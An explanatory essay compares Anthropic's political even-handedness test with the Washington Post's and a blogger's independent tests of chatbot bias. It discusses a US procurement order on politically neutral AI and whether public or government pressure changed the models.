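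Anthropic used its own model, Claude, as the grader, which invites suspicion. As a check, it had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful but did not do what the prompt asked. The comparison between chatbots was also uneven, because Claude ran with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

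A bigger limitation is that when the evidence strongly favours one side, a model that makes both cases look equally strong does well on even-handedness but badly on truth-seeking.

### What outsiders found

Independent tests give much less favorable results. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and recorded whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results, and the table shows them alongside Anthropic's scores for earlier models from the same companies.

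| Company | Even-handedness, Anthropic's 2025 test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, Post's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

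The two columns can both be right, because a model may write equally good essays for either party on request and still favour one when someone asks a direct question that allows for only one opinion.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce the Post's findings. A blogger who repeated the test for *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* got similar results with the Post's instructions, but most of the effect disappeared as the blogger relaxed them.

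| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a model that also says no is not showing left-wing bias. But an answer can mention both sides and still favor one. When the blogger scored the remaining answers more strictly, 73% of GPT-5.5's still showed some preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. The blogger used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to do the scoring, but checked samples by hand.

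Gab's Arya, which its makers promote as conservative, shows how much the choice of test can affect the result. When Brookings gave seven chatbots multiple-choice political quizzes, Arya was the most conservative, scoring in the furthest-right category on one quiz. In the Post's test, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, but a model can also learn to choose conservative answers on a quiz without learning to make conservative arguments.

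### Correcting a slant or imposing one

Supporters of the order can point to most independent tests, which find that mainstream chatbots lean left, and to OpenAI's own test, which found that liberal prompts pulled answers further from neutral than conservative ones did. The government is also a customer and may choose what it buys. Neutrality seems popular too. In a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, 10,000 Americans judged chatbot answers and preferred neutral ones, even to answers that matched their own party. Harrison (2025) reports that the researchers could make many models more neutral with a small change to the prompt, so compliance need not be expensive.

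Critics reply that the order replaces one slant with another. It calls DEI a dogma but doesn't call any conservative idea one. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* raises the question of what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. Models may also lean left for reasons other than activism. The blogger who repeated the Post's test suggests that models defer to expert consensus on subjects like vaccines and tariffs, and that companies build them for a world in which even conservatives often support public healthcare. Scholars the Post quoted add that a middle position is still a position, and that it tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger.

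The critics are right about the wording, but they conclude too much from the fact that perfect neutrality is impossible. People of any politics can recognise the fault in a model that argues well for one party and badly for the other, and paired prompts can detect it without anyone defining the political centre. The danger comes from letting officials decide which ideas count as ideological. GSA reduced that danger by deleting the list of principles, but some of it remains because GSA reserved the right to test for "ideological content", which it has not defined.

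### Did the pressure change the models?

The evidence is strongest that public anger and company owners change what these systems produce. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people within days of the outcry and admitted the fault. Investors cannot have caused the pause, because the sharp fall in its parent company's shares came the following Monday. In July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, xAI's owner Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low fertility instead. Brookings found that Grok had moved to the right on one of two quizzes, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

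There is much less evidence that the government changed any model. Brookings tested mainstream chatbots in about late 2025 and found no meaningful move to the right compared with results from 2024. The tests were probably too early to detect any effect of the procurement rules.

Anthropic published its test less than four months after the order, and Fortune (2025) reported it in the context of the campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic says it had trained Claude on related traits since early 2024 and had reported on political bias since February 2025. OpenAI likewise described its October test as the result of months of work. The timing suggests that the order may still have affected when and how prominently Anthropic published.

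OMB's guidance gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test. It came out four weeks after Anthropic published a test of this kind. OMB may have borrowed the idea, but Anthropic had already been using paired prompts, and the guidance cites no source.

Influence is easier to document in the contracts. Vendors objected to the neutrality wording, GSA removed most of it, and a GSA spokesperson said the revised clause "reflects that engagement". The companies subject to the fairness standard helped to write it, as they did with New York's audit law.

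Researchers could test whether the order changed the models by running the same prompts on versions released before and after each rule. This test could still miss an effect, because the order covers only what agencies buy. A company could give its government customers a different system prompt and leave the public chatbot unchanged.
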